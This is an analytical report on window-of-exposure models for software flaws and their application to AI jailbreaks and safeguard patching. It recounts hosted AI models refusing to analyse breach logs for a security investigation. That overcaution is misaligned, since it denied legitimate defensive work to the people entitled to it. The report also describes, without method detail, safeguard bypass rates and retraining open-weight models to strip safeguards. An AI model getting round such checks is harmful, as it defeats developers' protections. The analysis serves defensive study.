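# Window-of-exposure models: how patch speed and exploitation speed decide harm, and what AI developers can control

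## What a window of exposure is and how it is measured

In computer security, a window of exposure is the period in which attackers can exploit a software flaw on systems that do not yet have the fix. The harm done in that time depends largely on how soon someone turns the flaw into a working attack and how soon the owners of the affected machines install the fix. Schneier (2000) coined the term in *Crypto-Gram*, a monthly security newsletter, and researchers have since turned it into a quantity they can estimate. Companies that build AI models now face a similar problem. Users find wordings that get a model to do what its developer meant to prevent, and the developer has to notice and block them before many others use them.

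### The events in the life of a flaw

A flaw's life starts with its introduction, when the maker ships code that contains it. Years may pass before anyone notices it. In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) examined the release histories of three encryption libraries, including OpenSSL, which much of the web relies on. The median flaw had been in released versions for 4.18 years when its patch came out.

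Discovery comes next. A researcher who finds the flaw will usually tell the maker, while a criminal or an intelligence service will usually keep it secret. Disclosure is the moment the flaw becomes public knowledge. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw to do harm, which its author may publish or keep private. Patch release is the moment the maker publishes a fix, and patch deployment is the installation of that fix on the systems that need it. A flaw may have one patch release and a million deployments, spread over many dates.

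Log4Shell was a flaw in a logging component that many Java programs contain. According to *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a policy report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a security researcher told Apache, the foundation that maintains the component, about the flaw on November 24, 2021. Apache had a patch ready when it announced the flaw on December 9, about two weeks later, but large numbers of systems still lacked the fix four months after that.

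These events need not occur in that order. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, an early paper on the subject, gives the same caveat for a similar list. Disclosure and patch release often happen at the same time, especially when the maker found the flaw itself. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) reconstructs one such case, in the mail server Apache James. The flaw received its catalogue number in August 2017 with no details attached, and the repaired version and the announcement both appeared on October 19.

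The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University mediates between the people who find flaws and the companies that must fix them. Its *CVD Case State Model Introduction* (CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure) tracks six events: the maker learns of the flaw, the maker has a fix ready, the fix reaches the affected systems, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and someone observes attacks. Six events can be ordered in 720 ways, but a maker cannot fix a flaw it does not know about and nobody can install a fix that does not exist, which leaves 120. *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD*, also from CERT/CC, reduces the number to 70 by assuming that the maker knows at least as much as the public and that a public exploit informs the public. In the best of these orderings, the fix is on every system before anyone outside hears of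 the flaw, while in the worst, attacks come first and deployment comes last.

Software makers can have a fix ready before the public learns of a flaw, or before attacks begin, much more often than chance would predict. CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* calculates how often each event would precede another if the next step were always chosen at random. The fix would be ready before the public knew in about 11% of cases, and before the first attacks in 37.5%. CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* examines 2,694 flaws that Microsoft patched between March 2017 and May 2020. The fix was ready before public awareness for 97% of them and before any observed attack for 99%. The 99% figure needs some care because it counts flaws that were never attacked as successes.

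### Zero-days and n-days

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists, and an n-day is one they exploit after the fix is out, on systems that lack it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated methods for repairing flaws, also treats the patch's release as the point where a zero-day becomes an n-day. In these terms, 39 of Microsoft's 2,694 flaws were zero-days.

The owner of a system with an n-day flaw can install the patch immediately, but a zero-day has no patch, so the owner has to find a workaround, isolate the system or accept the risk. Releasing a patch also helps attackers who have not yet found the flaw. As CSET points out, they can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the maker repaired. The time owners take to install a patch and the time attackers take to exploit what it reveals therefore both start at its release.

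CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three meanings of "zero-day attack" in use: an attack before the maker knows of the flaw, an attack before a fix exists, and an attack before the public knows. An attack using Log4Shell a few days after the researcher reported it, and before any fix was out, would be a zero-day under the last two meanings but not the first, so two analysts could count it differently without noticing that they disagreed. The second meaning is the useful one for a model of exposure, because owners have nothing to deploy until a fix exists.

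### Dating the first attack

Time to exploit is the number of days from a flaw's patch to its first observed exploitation. It is negative when exploitation comes first, so its sign distinguishes flaws exploited before a patch from those exploited after. Some datasets count from disclosure instead, so their figures are not directly comparable with those counted from the patch.

The length of the window is simple to define but hard to measure. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed*, gathered public, machine-readable records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. They could date the disclosure of 98% of these flaws but a patch for only 15.7%, partly because records often mention a fix without its release date. Most of their exploitation dates are the days on which a catalogue of known exploited flaws listed the flaw, so the attacks began earlier, in some cases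 by years.

After setting aside bulk listings and pairs of dates they could not put in order, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had 366 flaws left. For 307 of them, the recorded patch precedes the recorded exploitation. For the other 59, exploitation comes first, by a median of 7.6 days. These figures are weak evidence of how attackers behave, since a late catalogue entry can make a zero-day look like an n-day. The results are also sensitive to small classification errors. In a first run, one data collector had recorded publications of exploit code as attacks, which supplied 40% of the exploitation dates. After the researchers corrected this, the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" fell from 458 to 86.

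### Exposure in system-days

These dates can be used to calculate exposure in system-days. One system-day is one system open to a usable exploit for one day. Suppose N systems are affected and each unpatched system installs the fix at a constant daily rate β, the deployment rate. Then N·e^(−βt) systems remain unpatched t days after the patch, and the average system waits 1/β days.

If exploitation starts L days after the patch, exposure is the sum of the unpatched systems over every day from L onwards:

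exposure = N · e^(−βL) / β

If exploitation starts d days before the patch, all N systems are open for those d days, and then the usual decline begins:

exposure = N · (d + 1/β)

The two formulas meet at patch day, where both give N/β.

Lohn and Jackson (2022) get a realistic β from a half-life of 100 days in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, the technical companion to the CSET report. That half-life traces back to records that Nappa, Johnson and colleagues collected from 8.4 million computers. If half the systems have the fix after 100 days, β is ln 2 divided by 100, or about 1/144. Each unpatched system has roughly a 0.7% chance of getting the fix on any given day, and the average delay is 144 days. The results for 1,000 systems are below.

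| Exploitation starts | Average delay (1/β) | Systems unpatched at that point | Exposure in system-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days before the patch | 144 days | 1,000 | 151,000 |
| On patch day | 144 days | 1,000 | 144,000 |
| 55 days after the patch | 144 days | 683 | 98,500 |
| 55 days after the patch | 29 days | 149 | 4,300 |
| 7 days before the patch | 29 days | 1,000 | 35,900 |

When owners patch slowly, a 55-day head start for defenders removes only about a third of the exposure, because 683 of the 1,000 systems are still unpatched when it ends. If deployment is five times faster, the same head start leaves 4,300 system-days of exposure, 23 times less than with slow deployment. Without a head start, the same speed-up would cut exposure only fivefold. The difference arises because β and L multiply each other in the exponent, so time before the first attack helps only to the extent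 that owners use it to patch.

By this measure, a zero-day adds little exposure when patches are deployed slowly. Seven days of exploitation before the patch account for 7,000 of 144,000 system-days, under 5%, and slow deployment accounts for the rest. The zero-day share grows as deployment speeds up. With an average delay of 29 days, the same week makes up a fifth of the exposure, and if every system received the fix immediately, only N·d would remain.

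### What the formula takes for granted

System-days count opportunities for attack, and three assumptions stand between that count and actual harm.

One assumption is that all targets are equal. A day of exposure counts the same for a hospital's patient database as for a forgotten test machine, and all owners patch at the same rate β. The second part is false. *Prioritization to Prediction*, a study by the security research firm Cyentia, reports that organisations take about 22 days to reach a given milestone in fixing flaws in Google and Microsoft products, and about 900 days to reach it for Linux and SAP software. Suppose that these were average delays and that each applied to 500 of the 1,000 systems. Exploitation on patch day would produce 461,000 system-days of exposure, 98% of them on the slow half. A 55-day head start for defenders would remove 92% of the exposure of the fast half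 but only 6% of the exposure of the slow half. A model with a single average rate would miss this difference.

The formula also assumes that attacks arrive with constant intensity, which they do not. Cyentia found that exploited flaws with published exploit code drew nearly 15 times the exploitation activity of those without it, across six times as many organisations. The assumption distorts the zero-day term, N·d, most. That term treats every system as open to attack in the days before the patch, so it can overstate harm when only one group holds the exploit and uses it on a handful of victims. It can also understate harm if the group chose those victims because they are important.

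Finally, the formula assumes that every owner wants the fix and eventually installs it. Some cannot accept the downtime, or fear that the patch will break something else. CERT/CC describes "forever day" flaws, which stay unpatched indefinitely because the maker has ended support, the maker no longer exists, or the owner has decided never to install the fix. That last choice may be more common in safety-critical systems than in office computing, and it can be reasonable where other protections are in place. But it invalidates the formula, because a half-life of 100 days is consistent with 500 owners who patch within 100 days and 500 who never will. In that case, exposure grows by 500 system-days every day for as long as the exploit works and the machines keep running.

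### From software to AI models

Whether owners have any say in deployment depends on how the maker delivers the product. CERT/CC separates traditional software, where the maker publishes a fix that other people must learn of and install, from online services, where the maker runs the software and can install a fix as soon as it is ready. AI models come in both forms. A hosted model runs only on servers that its provider controls, and users reach it over the internet. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produced. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* discusses two recent Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

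In AI, the counterpart of an exploit is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests, so many people can use a single discovery. One defence is a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones. A provider can retrain or replace a classifier without changing the main model, so updating it is the closest equivalent to a software patch. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites tests in which sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

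*Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026) recounts an episode from July 2026 that shows how hosted and downloaded models differ in practice. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, was investigating a break-in to its own systems and gave the attack records to hosted models for analysis. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the investigators ran GLM 5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis. An attacker can also run a downloaded model, and can retrain it to disable its built-in safeguards, as research reviewed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has shown.

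Such a user completely breaks the formula's assumption that owners are willing to install the fix, because the fix is meant to stop the person who would have to install it. The same three quantities still describe the window: d, the days of exploitation before a fix; L, the days of grace after it; and β, the rate at which the fix reaches the systems that need it. Who sets each of them depends on whether the product is a program on a million machines, a model on its provider's own servers, or a file that anyone can copy.

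## 2000–2001: the first models of a vulnerability's life

The first models of the window grew out of an argument over whether researchers should publish the flaws they find. Supporters of full disclosure wanted researchers to publish every detail, sometimes including working exploit code, while opponents wanted them to tell only the software's maker. Schneier traces full disclosure to frustration with earlier secrecy. CERT/CC, founded in 1988, used to check each report, alert the maker and publish only once a fix existed. Makers therefore had no reason to hurry, and many flaws went unfixed for years. Researchers began posting their findings on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq to force makers to respond.

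On July 26, 2000, Marcus Ranum, whose company sold intrusion detection software, attacked the practice of publishing exploits in a keynote at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. *Silence the best security policy* (Lemos, 2000) reports that he called people who write hacking tools "weapons dealers" who armed "script kiddies", attackers who run tools they could not have written. He then answered the arguments for disclosure one by one in *The Network Police Blotter* (2000), his column in the system administrators' magazine *;login:*. To rebut the claim that a published exploit forces users to install the patch, he cited a survey in which more than 60% of sites ran web servers with documented flaws. Supporters of disclosure also claimed that attackers already know about the flaw, but he replied that usually only a few do, and that publication spreads the knowledge to the rest.

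Weld Pond, a researcher at the security firm @Stake, answered Ranum in ZDNet's *Do security holes demand full disclosure?* He had found that software makers responded much faster to researchers who planned to publish, and Microsoft and Lotus had recently fixed the flaws he reported within two weeks. He conceded that keeping flaws secret would mean fewer script kiddies, but said it would give attackers who could find or buy their own flaws many months to use them. Ranum and Pond agreed that many users never install patches, but neither had counted the break-ins that followed.

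### Schneier's curve of danger

In September 2000 Schneier recast the quarrel as a disagreement about how to shrink the window of exposure. He divided the life of a flaw into five phases. In phase 1 the flaw exists but nobody has found it. In phase 2 a few people know of the flaw and nobody is defending against it, so the risk may be enormous or nil, depending on who those people are. Phase 3 begins when someone announces the flaw. In phase 4 someone publishes an automatic attack tool, and the number of people able to use the flaw grows very quickly. Phase 5 begins when the maker releases a patch, after which the risk declines as owners install it. Some phases may never happen, since a patch can come before any attack tool and some makers never release a patch.

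His sequel of November 2001, also in *Crypto-Gram*, describes a graph of danger against time in which the window of exposure is the area under the curve. Danger rises as more people learn of the flaw and jumps by orders of magnitude when someone writes a tool to exploit it. Schneier says the jump happens because a tool lets unskilled people carry out the attack and can be copied for free. The patch reduces the danger, but never to zero.

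The area under this curve differs from a count of system-days, which treats every day on an unpatched machine alike. Suppose 1,000 machines lack a fix during a week when five people know of the flaw, and 500 still lack it in a later week, when anyone can download the tool. The first week contains 7,000 system-days and the second 3,500, yet Schneier's curve would be far higher in the second. His measure tracks actual harm more closely because it includes the number of attackers. But he gave danger no unit and estimated no values, so nobody could use the curve to calculate an area or compare two flaws.

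Schneier described two ways to make the area smaller. Supporters of secrecy try to shrink it "in space", by limiting how many people know about the flaw and have tools to exploit it. He thought this unenforceable, because one person's silence does not stop someone else from finding and publishing the same flaw. Supporters of disclosure try to shrink the window in time, by pressing software makers to release patches sooner. That fails when administrators ignore the patches. In early 2000, for example, thieves stole credit card numbers through a flaw in Microsoft's web server, even though a patch had been available for a year and a half.

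Schneier concluded that no central authority controls the window, and he recommended detection and response instead. In his view, detecting attacks in progress, whichever flaw they use, could close the window completely. That claim is too strong, since an attacker may copy a database before the attack is detected. Schneier also had a commercial interest in the claim, and he openly said so. He had founded a company that monitored customers' networks.

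### The states of a flaw and of a machine

Three months later, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh compared curves like Schneier's with records of real break-ins. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, give a flaw seven possible states:

- Birth: the maker ships a product that contains the flaw. Flaws that the maker removes before release do not count.
- Discovery: someone realises that the flaw has consequences for security.
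- Disclosure: the discoverer tells a wider audience, which may be a public mailing list or only the maker. This is broader than disclosure in the sense of public knowledge.
- Correction: the maker releases a patch or a change of settings that removes the flaw.
- Publicity: news of the flaw spreads widely, for instance through the press or an official advisory.
- Scripting: someone simplifies the attack, as a program or a step-by-step recipe, so that people with little skill can carry it out.
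- Death: the number of machines open to the attack becomes insignificant, because owners have patched or retired them, or attackers lose interest.

Birth, discovery and disclosure always come in that order, though discovery and disclosure may happen at nearly the same time. The later states can come in any order. In all three cases below, correction came before scripting, whereas Schneier's standard sequence put the attack tool before the patch.

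A machine's state is hardened when its owner has installed every security-related correction, vulnerable when at least one is missing, and compromised once an attacker has broken in. Most machines move back and forth between hardened and vulnerable as new corrections appear and owners install them. These definitions don't account for zero-days, because a machine with every available correction counts as hardened even if an attacker knows of a flaw that none of them fixes.

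### Three cases from the CERT/CC files

Arbaugh and his co-authors used incidents reported to CERT/CC between 1996 and 1999. They counted the incidents for every known flaw and chose the three flaws with the most. They read the summary of each incident and kept it only if the evidence clearly showed a successful intrusion through that flaw. If logs showed break-ins but not their dates, they used the date someone obtained the logs, which put a few artificial spikes in the monthly counts.

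The flaw with the longest record was in phf, a small program that came with two common web servers and let visitors search a staff directory. It did not filter one character out of the visitor's input, so an attacker could run commands on the server by requesting a specially written web address. Jennifer Myers disclosed the flaw on Bugtraq, and IBM, CERT/CC and its Australian counterpart published corrections within weeks. Intrusions did not rise sharply until August 1996, six months after disclosure. The first script to exploit the flaw could only copy the server's password file, and most reported intrusions did only that, although the flaw allowed much more. Arbaugh and colleagues take this as a sign that the attackers were running a tool they did not understand.

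IMAP lets people read email that stays on a server. The University of Washington's IMAP server software had two flaws, found more than a year apart. For the second, the university announced a problem and linked to a fix without saying what was wrong. Six days later, an anonymous writer posted the details and a script to Bugtraq. The incident reports rarely recorded which flaw an attacker had used, so the study combines the two flaws, but its monthly counts show two separate waves.

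BIND translates internet names into numerical addresses. CERT/CC itself disclosed the flaw, and attackers exploited it for about six months, a much shorter period than in the other cases. The study attributes the shorter period to the care administrators take with machines the internet depends on.

| Flaw | Fix available | First script | Gap | Duration of intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phf | February 1996 | June 1996 | about 4 months | to November 1998 |
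| IMAP, first flaw | March 2, 1997 | May 1, 1997 | 60 days | a year or more |
| IMAP, second flaw | July 10, 1998 | July 16, 1998 | 6 days | a year or more |
| BIND | April 1998 | about June 1998 | almost 2 months | about 6 months |

In each case, according to Arbaugh and his co-authors, patches were available at least a month before sites reported intrusions, and timely patching would have prevented almost all of them. The second IMAP flaw may be an exception to the one-month gap, since a script was public within a week of the fix and the intrusion reports do not separate the two flaws.

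Their main finding for the debate over disclosure was that widespread intrusions followed the release of a script to exploit a flaw, not the announcement of the flaw. There was little activity for four months after the phf flaw was announced. But they also note that a script can only follow disclosure, so disclosure may still contribute indirectly. They concede that better patching would mostly stop nuisance attacks by script kiddies, and that skilled attackers would probably still succeed, though defenders could spot them more easily with fewer nuisance attacks to sort through.

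### Intrusions and the square root of time

In *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations*, the same group (Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues, 2000) looked for a formula for intrusions over time. In the CERT/CC records, most intrusions came early in the exploit cycle, soon after the script was released, and then tailed off over many months. The group had expected a curve like Schneier's, which they labelled "intuitive (but incorrect)", in which attacks build up slowly, peak around the patch's release and then decline.

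A monthly count of this kind produces a running total that climbs steeply and then flattens. Browne and colleagues fitted it with

C = I + S·√M

where C is the cumulative number of reported incidents and M is the number of months since the start of the exploit cycle. S is the slope, the number of incidents added each time √M grows by one, and it serves as the measure of severity. I is the intercept, the value that the line would have at month zero. They estimated I and S separately for each flaw, and then tested the same form on flaws in mountd and statd, two programs that help machines share files over a network.

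The table gives their estimates. R² is the share of the variation in C that the fitted line accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. The last two columns show R² when the line uses the logarithm of time, and then time itself, instead of the square root.

| Flaw | I | S | R², square root | R², logarithm | R², plain time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phf | −378 | 240 | 0.939 | 0.910 | 0.881 |
| IMAP, both flaws | −167 | 126 | 0.981 | 0.952 | 0.971 |
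| BIND | −50 | 60 | 0.908 | 0.903 | 0.884 |
| mountd | −84 | 72 | 0.839 | 0.868 | 0.761 |
| statd | −10 | 52 | 0.857 | 0.935 | 0.707 |

For phf, the formula gives −378 + 240 × 3 = 342 incidents after nine months, 582 after 16 months and 822 after 25. The monthly rate, S/(2√M), falls from 40 incidents in month nine to 24 in month 25. Browne and her co-authors wanted incident teams to fit the line to the first few months of data on a new flaw, project it forward and plan their staffing. Companies that test patches before installing them could also use the slope to decide how long to test.

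The formula fails at both ends of the phf record. It gives a negative number of incidents for the first two and a half months. In month 30, about where the record ends, it still adds 22 incidents a month, and it would never stop adding them. Browne and her co-authors acknowledge that it cannot show when an exploit cycle will end.

### How much the records can support

The regression is weaker evidence than it looks, because a running total can only rise and almost any rising line will fit it well. For IMAP, R² is 0.971 with plain time and 0.981 with its square root. For mountd and statd, the two flaws meant to test the model, the logarithm fits better than the square root. The researchers suggested that more months of data would favour the square root, but they did not yet have that data. They also did not try the use they recommended, which would have meant fitting the line to a flaw's early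 months and comparing its projection with the later ones.

Even so, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* describes this work as the main exception to a general lack of data on exploitation after disclosure.

Both studies rely on reports that victims chose to send. Many companies kept quiet to avoid bad publicity, and skilled attackers erased the evidence of how they got in. If victims reported a constant share of intrusions, I and S would shrink by the same factor and the curve would keep its shape. But the researchers say that administrators tire of an old flaw and stop reporting it. Some of the flattening that the square root captures may therefore come from less reporting, not fewer attacks.

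Choosing the flaws with the most incidents also affects the result, because a flaw that five people used quietly for a year before the patch would never have reached the top three. Arbaugh and his co-authors could not confirm rumours that attackers had known of the BIND flaw for months before the advisory. The records are good evidence that mass attacks came after the fix, but very weak evidence about zero-days, which nobody measured systematically until later.

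Neither study measures how quickly owners patched. The regression has no counterpart to β, the deployment rate. S combines the number of unpatched machines, the number of attackers and the willingness of victims to report, so a team could not tell which of them caused a steep slope. The fitted line gives a total of about 940 reported phf intrusions after 30 months, which shows that some owners had not patched, but not whether they were a large majority or a small remnant.

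### Slow patching as common ground

The studies led security researchers to believe that most harm comes after a fix exists, when people with ready-made tools attack machines whose owners have not installed it. By February 2001, according to Jackson (2001) in *Cyber Eye*, Ranum had similarly decided that slow installation did more damage than publishing flaws.

Ranum's remedy, in his slides *Script Kiddiez Suck*, was "patch streaming". Programs would fetch and install their own security fixes, shut down, or run with fewer functions, as the owner preferred. In the system-days formula, this means a very high β. Ranum predicted the problem would be over in five years.

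Jackson thought the idea was technically easy, since antivirus programs already updated themselves, but that administrators would be hard to persuade. They distrusted changes they had not approved, and many deliberately stayed a version or two behind to avoid being unpaid testers. Schneier did not blame them either. He wrote that there were too many patches and that many were badly made.

The same belief was also used to argue for secrecy. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (October 2001), Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, listed five recent worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine. He wrote that all five attacked flaws for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and that some reused the published code. Patches had been available for up to a year, yet few people had installed them. Culp argued that publication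 had therefore failed to make users patch, and that researchers should stop giving attackers instructions.

In his sequel, a reply to Culp, Schneier agreed that distributing easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible, and he wanted researchers to give makers a few weeks' notice before publishing. But he thought makers would go back to ignoring flaws if the public pressure stopped. Their disagreement depended on how quickly makers would fix flaws that nobody was allowed to publish, and on how many attackers already knew of those flaws. Neither man had data on either question, and the fact that patching was slow did not answer them. Both assumed that finding and patching flaws reduces harm, an assumption Eric Rescorla would soon question.

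## 2002–2006: does finding and patching flaws reduce harm?

Schneier had sympathised with administrators who put off patches. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, calculated when a server owner who cannot test every patch should install one. A patch can crash a server, clash with its settings or fail to fix the flaw, and each of these problems takes staff time to deal with, as a break-in does.

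### The cost of patching too early

Their model has two cost curves, where t is the number of days since the patch came out:

cost of patching = p_fail(t) · e_recover + e_patch

cost of not patching = p_breach(t) · e_breach

p_fail(t) is the chance that the patch is faulty although nobody has reported a problem by day t. It falls as other people install the patch without trouble. p_breach(t) is the chance of a break-in on an unpatched system, which rises as attack tools spread. The other terms are expenses: installing the patch, recovering from a bad one, and recovering from a break-in. The owner should patch on the first day when patching costs no more than not patching. If installation is nearly free and a break-in costs C times as much to clean up as a bad patch, that is the first day when p_fail(t) ≤ C · p_breach(t).

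Beattie and his co-authors estimated p_fail from 136 entries, dated 1999 to 2001, in a public catalogue of flaws. Makers issued patches for 112 of these flaws and later revised or withdrew 20 of the patches, about 18%. Three of the replacements were faulty too. Half of the faults came to light within 17.5 days, though one took 500. Reports of bad patches dropped off after about 10 days and again after about 30, so the study recommends patching at one of those two points, except that high-risk sites with staff to test patches should still install them at once.

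The estimate covers only half of the model, because nobody could work out p_breach from the CERT/CC records. Many victims never reported, and nobody knew how many machines were vulnerable. The 10 and 30 days therefore reflect the quality of patches but not the speed of attackers. Beattie and his co-authors also joke in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, since somebody has to install a bad patch before others can learn that it is bad.

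Patching when the two curves cross also need not minimise the owner's expected loss, although the study claims it does. An owner who waits until day t runs the risk of a break-in before then, p_breach(t), and then the remaining risk of a bad patch, so the quantity to minimise is the sum of the two expected costs. Suppose p_fail starts at 18% and halves every 17.5 days, the chance of a break-in grows by 0.2 percentage points a day, and a break-in costs five times as much as a bad patch. The curves cross on day 11. If a bad patch costs 1, the expected loss is 0.23 from patching that day and 0.18 from patching immediately. Waiting reduces the expected loss only if the expected cost of a bad patch falls faster than the expected cost of a break-in rises.

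Within a company, different people are often responsible for preventing downtime and break-ins. In slides from 2005, Shostack, a co-author of the study, describes "huge fights" between operations staff, who are rated on uptime, and security staff, who are rated on break-ins.

### OpenSSL and the Slapper worm

On July 30, 2002, the OpenSSL developers announced a flaw that let an attacker take over a web server by sending it an overlong piece of data. Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, measured how quickly server owners responded. He searched Google for secure web pages using 10,000 random dictionary words, and his final sample was 891 servers that advertised OpenSSL. Twice a day he sent each server a message one byte too long, which repaired servers rejected and vulnerable ones accepted without harm.

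He expected these owners to do better than most. They had chosen to run security software, the flaw gave away the whole server, and the major open-source suppliers had updates out within two days. But after one week only 23% of the servers had a fix, and after two weeks more than two thirds were still vulnerable. He fitted the first four weeks with

V = 36 · e^(−0.11t) + 60

where V is the percentage still vulnerable after t days. Owners who were going to respond did so with an average delay of about nine days, and the other 60% did nothing.

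Slapper, a worm that exploited the flaw, was reported on September 13, 45 days after the announcement. Almost 60% of the servers were still vulnerable. For every 1,000 servers, the fitted curve gives about 30,000 server-days without a fix between the announcement and the worm, 89% of them on servers whose owners had not responded. So faster patching by the owners who did respond could not have reduced the total much.

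The worm set off a second wave of patching, which levelled off with about a third of the servers still vulnerable. News of the worm had travelled through the same channels as news of the flaw, so the owners who waited had probably not done so out of ignorance. Rescorla suggested that their policy was to patch only when an exploit was in circulation. That fits the cost curves of Beattie and his co-authors, since a worm suddenly raises the chance of a break-in. Rescorla divided owners into three roughly equal groups: those who respond to a flaw, those who respond to an exploit, and those who never respond. His data covered one flaw in one product, but Donelan (2004) had seen a similar pattern so often that he called it the "40/40 rule". He wrote to a mailing list of network operators that about 40% of vulnerable systems get the patch before the exploit, whatever the timeline or publicity.

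Three findings from the OpenSSL study help explain why many servers stayed vulnerable. Owners could have removed the danger by changing one setting and restarting the server, but no more than ten seem to have done so, perhaps because most suppliers' advisories did not explain that this would work. Large hosting companies, where one decision can fix dozens of machines, did much better than small operators. By day 27, 15% of the 69 servers at the largest host were still vulnerable, against 71% of servers belonging to operators with fewer than five in the sample. Finally, the first repaired version of OpenSSL contained a mistake that let attackers crash servers. A corrected version followed within ten days, but owners who had already patched once tended not to patch again, and fewer than 5% of servers had the corrected version on day 27.

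Rescorla also found that nearly all the owners who responded to an announcement did so within three weeks, so he saw no point in withholding a flaw's details for more than a month after the fix.

### When disclosure helps and when it hurts

If most owners ignore a patch for weeks, its release helps attackers by revealing a flaw that most systems still have. Rescorla took this concern further in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, presented at a 2004 workshop on the economics of security. He asked whether a researcher who finds a flaw should tell the maker at all.

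His model compares two histories. In the first, a defender finds the flaw and the maker publishes a patch and an announcement together. Attacks begin only then, and the cost of this public exploitation is C_pub. In the second, an attacker finds the flaw and uses it quietly with a few associates until a victim notices. The cost of this private exploitation is C_priv. The maker then publishes a patch, and public exploitation follows as before, so the total cost is C_priv + C_pub.

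Now suppose a defender has just found a flaw that nobody else knows about. Let p_r be the chance that an attacker will rediscover it. Assuming, as Rescorla does, that only attackers rediscover flaws, the costs are:

| Defender's choice | Nobody rediscovers the flaw | An attacker rediscovers it |
|---|---|---|
| Report it, so that the maker publishes a patch | C_pub | C_pub |
| Keep silent | 0 | C_priv + C_pub |

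Reporting the flaw reduces the expected cost only if

p_r · (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Suppose private exploitation of a flaw would cause 20 intrusions, public exploitation would cause 100, and the chance of rediscovery is 10%. Keeping the flaw secret then leads to an expected 0.1 × (20 + 100) = 12 intrusions, while disclosing it leads to 100, so disclosure increases harm. Now suppose attackers would exploit the flaw privately for a long time, causing 400 intrusions, and the chance of rediscovery is 40%. Secrecy then leads to an expected 0.4 × (400 + 100) = 200 intrusions, and disclosure halves the harm.

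The speed of patching enters through C_pub. If harm is proportional to exposure in system-days, C_pub is N/β and C_priv is N·d, where d is the number of days of private use. Disclosure then helps when

p_r > 1/(1 + βd)

Rescorla cites an estimate that about a month passes between an attacker's discovery and the news reaching the public. With d = 30, the threshold depends on patching as follows:

| Average delay in patching (1/β) | Chance of rediscovery above which disclosure helps |
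|---|---|
| 144 days | 83% |
| 29 days | 49% |
| 9 days | 23% |
| 1 day | 3% |

The real thresholds are probably higher, because a small group with a private exploit attacks fewer machines per day than the public does afterwards. The thresholds fall again if the group picks the most valuable targets. Either way, the case against disclosure depends largely on patching being slow. Rescorla recognised this and recommended automatic patching to lower C_pub. He also noted that a maker might repair flaws silently in routine updates, which would avoid C_pub if attackers could not work out the flaw from the update, though there were already persistent rumours that they could.

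### Does the stock of flaws run down?

Rescorla had no direct data on rediscovery, so he estimated it from the rate at which people find flaws. He assumed that the next discovery is equally likely to be any of the flaws still in the program. If a program contains 1,000 flaws and people find 50 of them during its lifetime, the chance that someone rediscovers a particular one is at most 5%. The number of flaws left in a program is unknown, but if it is shrinking, people should find fewer each month.

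He looked for that trace in a public database of flaws. He first counted discoveries per quarter in one release each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, and found no statistically significant decline in any of them. Next he estimated when each of 1,391 flaws had first shipped and grouped them by year. Of the four years from 1997 to 2000, only 1999 showed a clear decline. The most favourable evidence of depletion came from pooling all the flaws, although he warned that this exaggerates the effect, since young programs cannot contain old flaws. The curve he fitted to the pooled data was

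finds per month = 31.3 · e^(−t/48.6)

where t is a flaw's age in months. This implies a stock of about 1,521 flaws and a 22% chance that someone finds any given flaw within the next year. The half-life is 2.8 years by this formula, and Rescorla gives it as about 2.5.

He therefore considered two possibilities. If the stock does not run down, it is effectively infinite, so p_r is close to zero and disclosure always hurts. If it runs down slowly, attackers will eventually find every flaw, so p_r is 1. Disclosure would then be better if the timing of harm didn't matter, but most people would rather suffer a given harm later than now. Economists express this preference as a discount rate, the percentage by which a harm counts for less with each year of delay. With a 3% rate, the expected cost of silence is 0.89 times (C_priv + C_pub), so disclosure helps only if private exploitation adds more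 than 12% to the cost. With a 12% rate, it must add more than 52%. Rescorla thought private exploitation was unlikely to add even 10%.

The argument depends heavily on that judgement, but his own inputs do not clearly support it. If a month of private use precedes patching that takes 144 days on average, it adds 30/144, or 21%, to the system-days of exposure. That is enough to justify disclosure at a 3% discount rate but not at 12%. The answer therefore depends on the discount rate chosen and on how intensively attackers use a private exploit, which nobody had measured.

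### The objections

Critics mostly attacked the low value of p_r. Cramer (2004), a security officer at Duke University, responded to a draft of the paper by pointing out that some types of flaw are discovered in clusters. When a new type of programming mistake becomes known, defenders and attackers both search for it, so they are likely to find the same flaws. In a Cryptography mailing list thread titled *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that long experience had taught him the same. Rescorla replied that the rate of independent rediscovery was an open question that deserved more study. Birger Tödtmann objected to the treatment of C_priv. Rescorla had imagined a small group breaking into machines by hand, but Tödtmann argued that a group with a private exploit could release a worm, which would make C_priv enormous.

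Rescorla deliberately made several assumptions that favoured disclosure, such as ignoring rediscovery by other defenders. His assumption that flaws are found in random order favoured the case against disclosure, as he admitted, and it is the one Cramer and Simon disputed.

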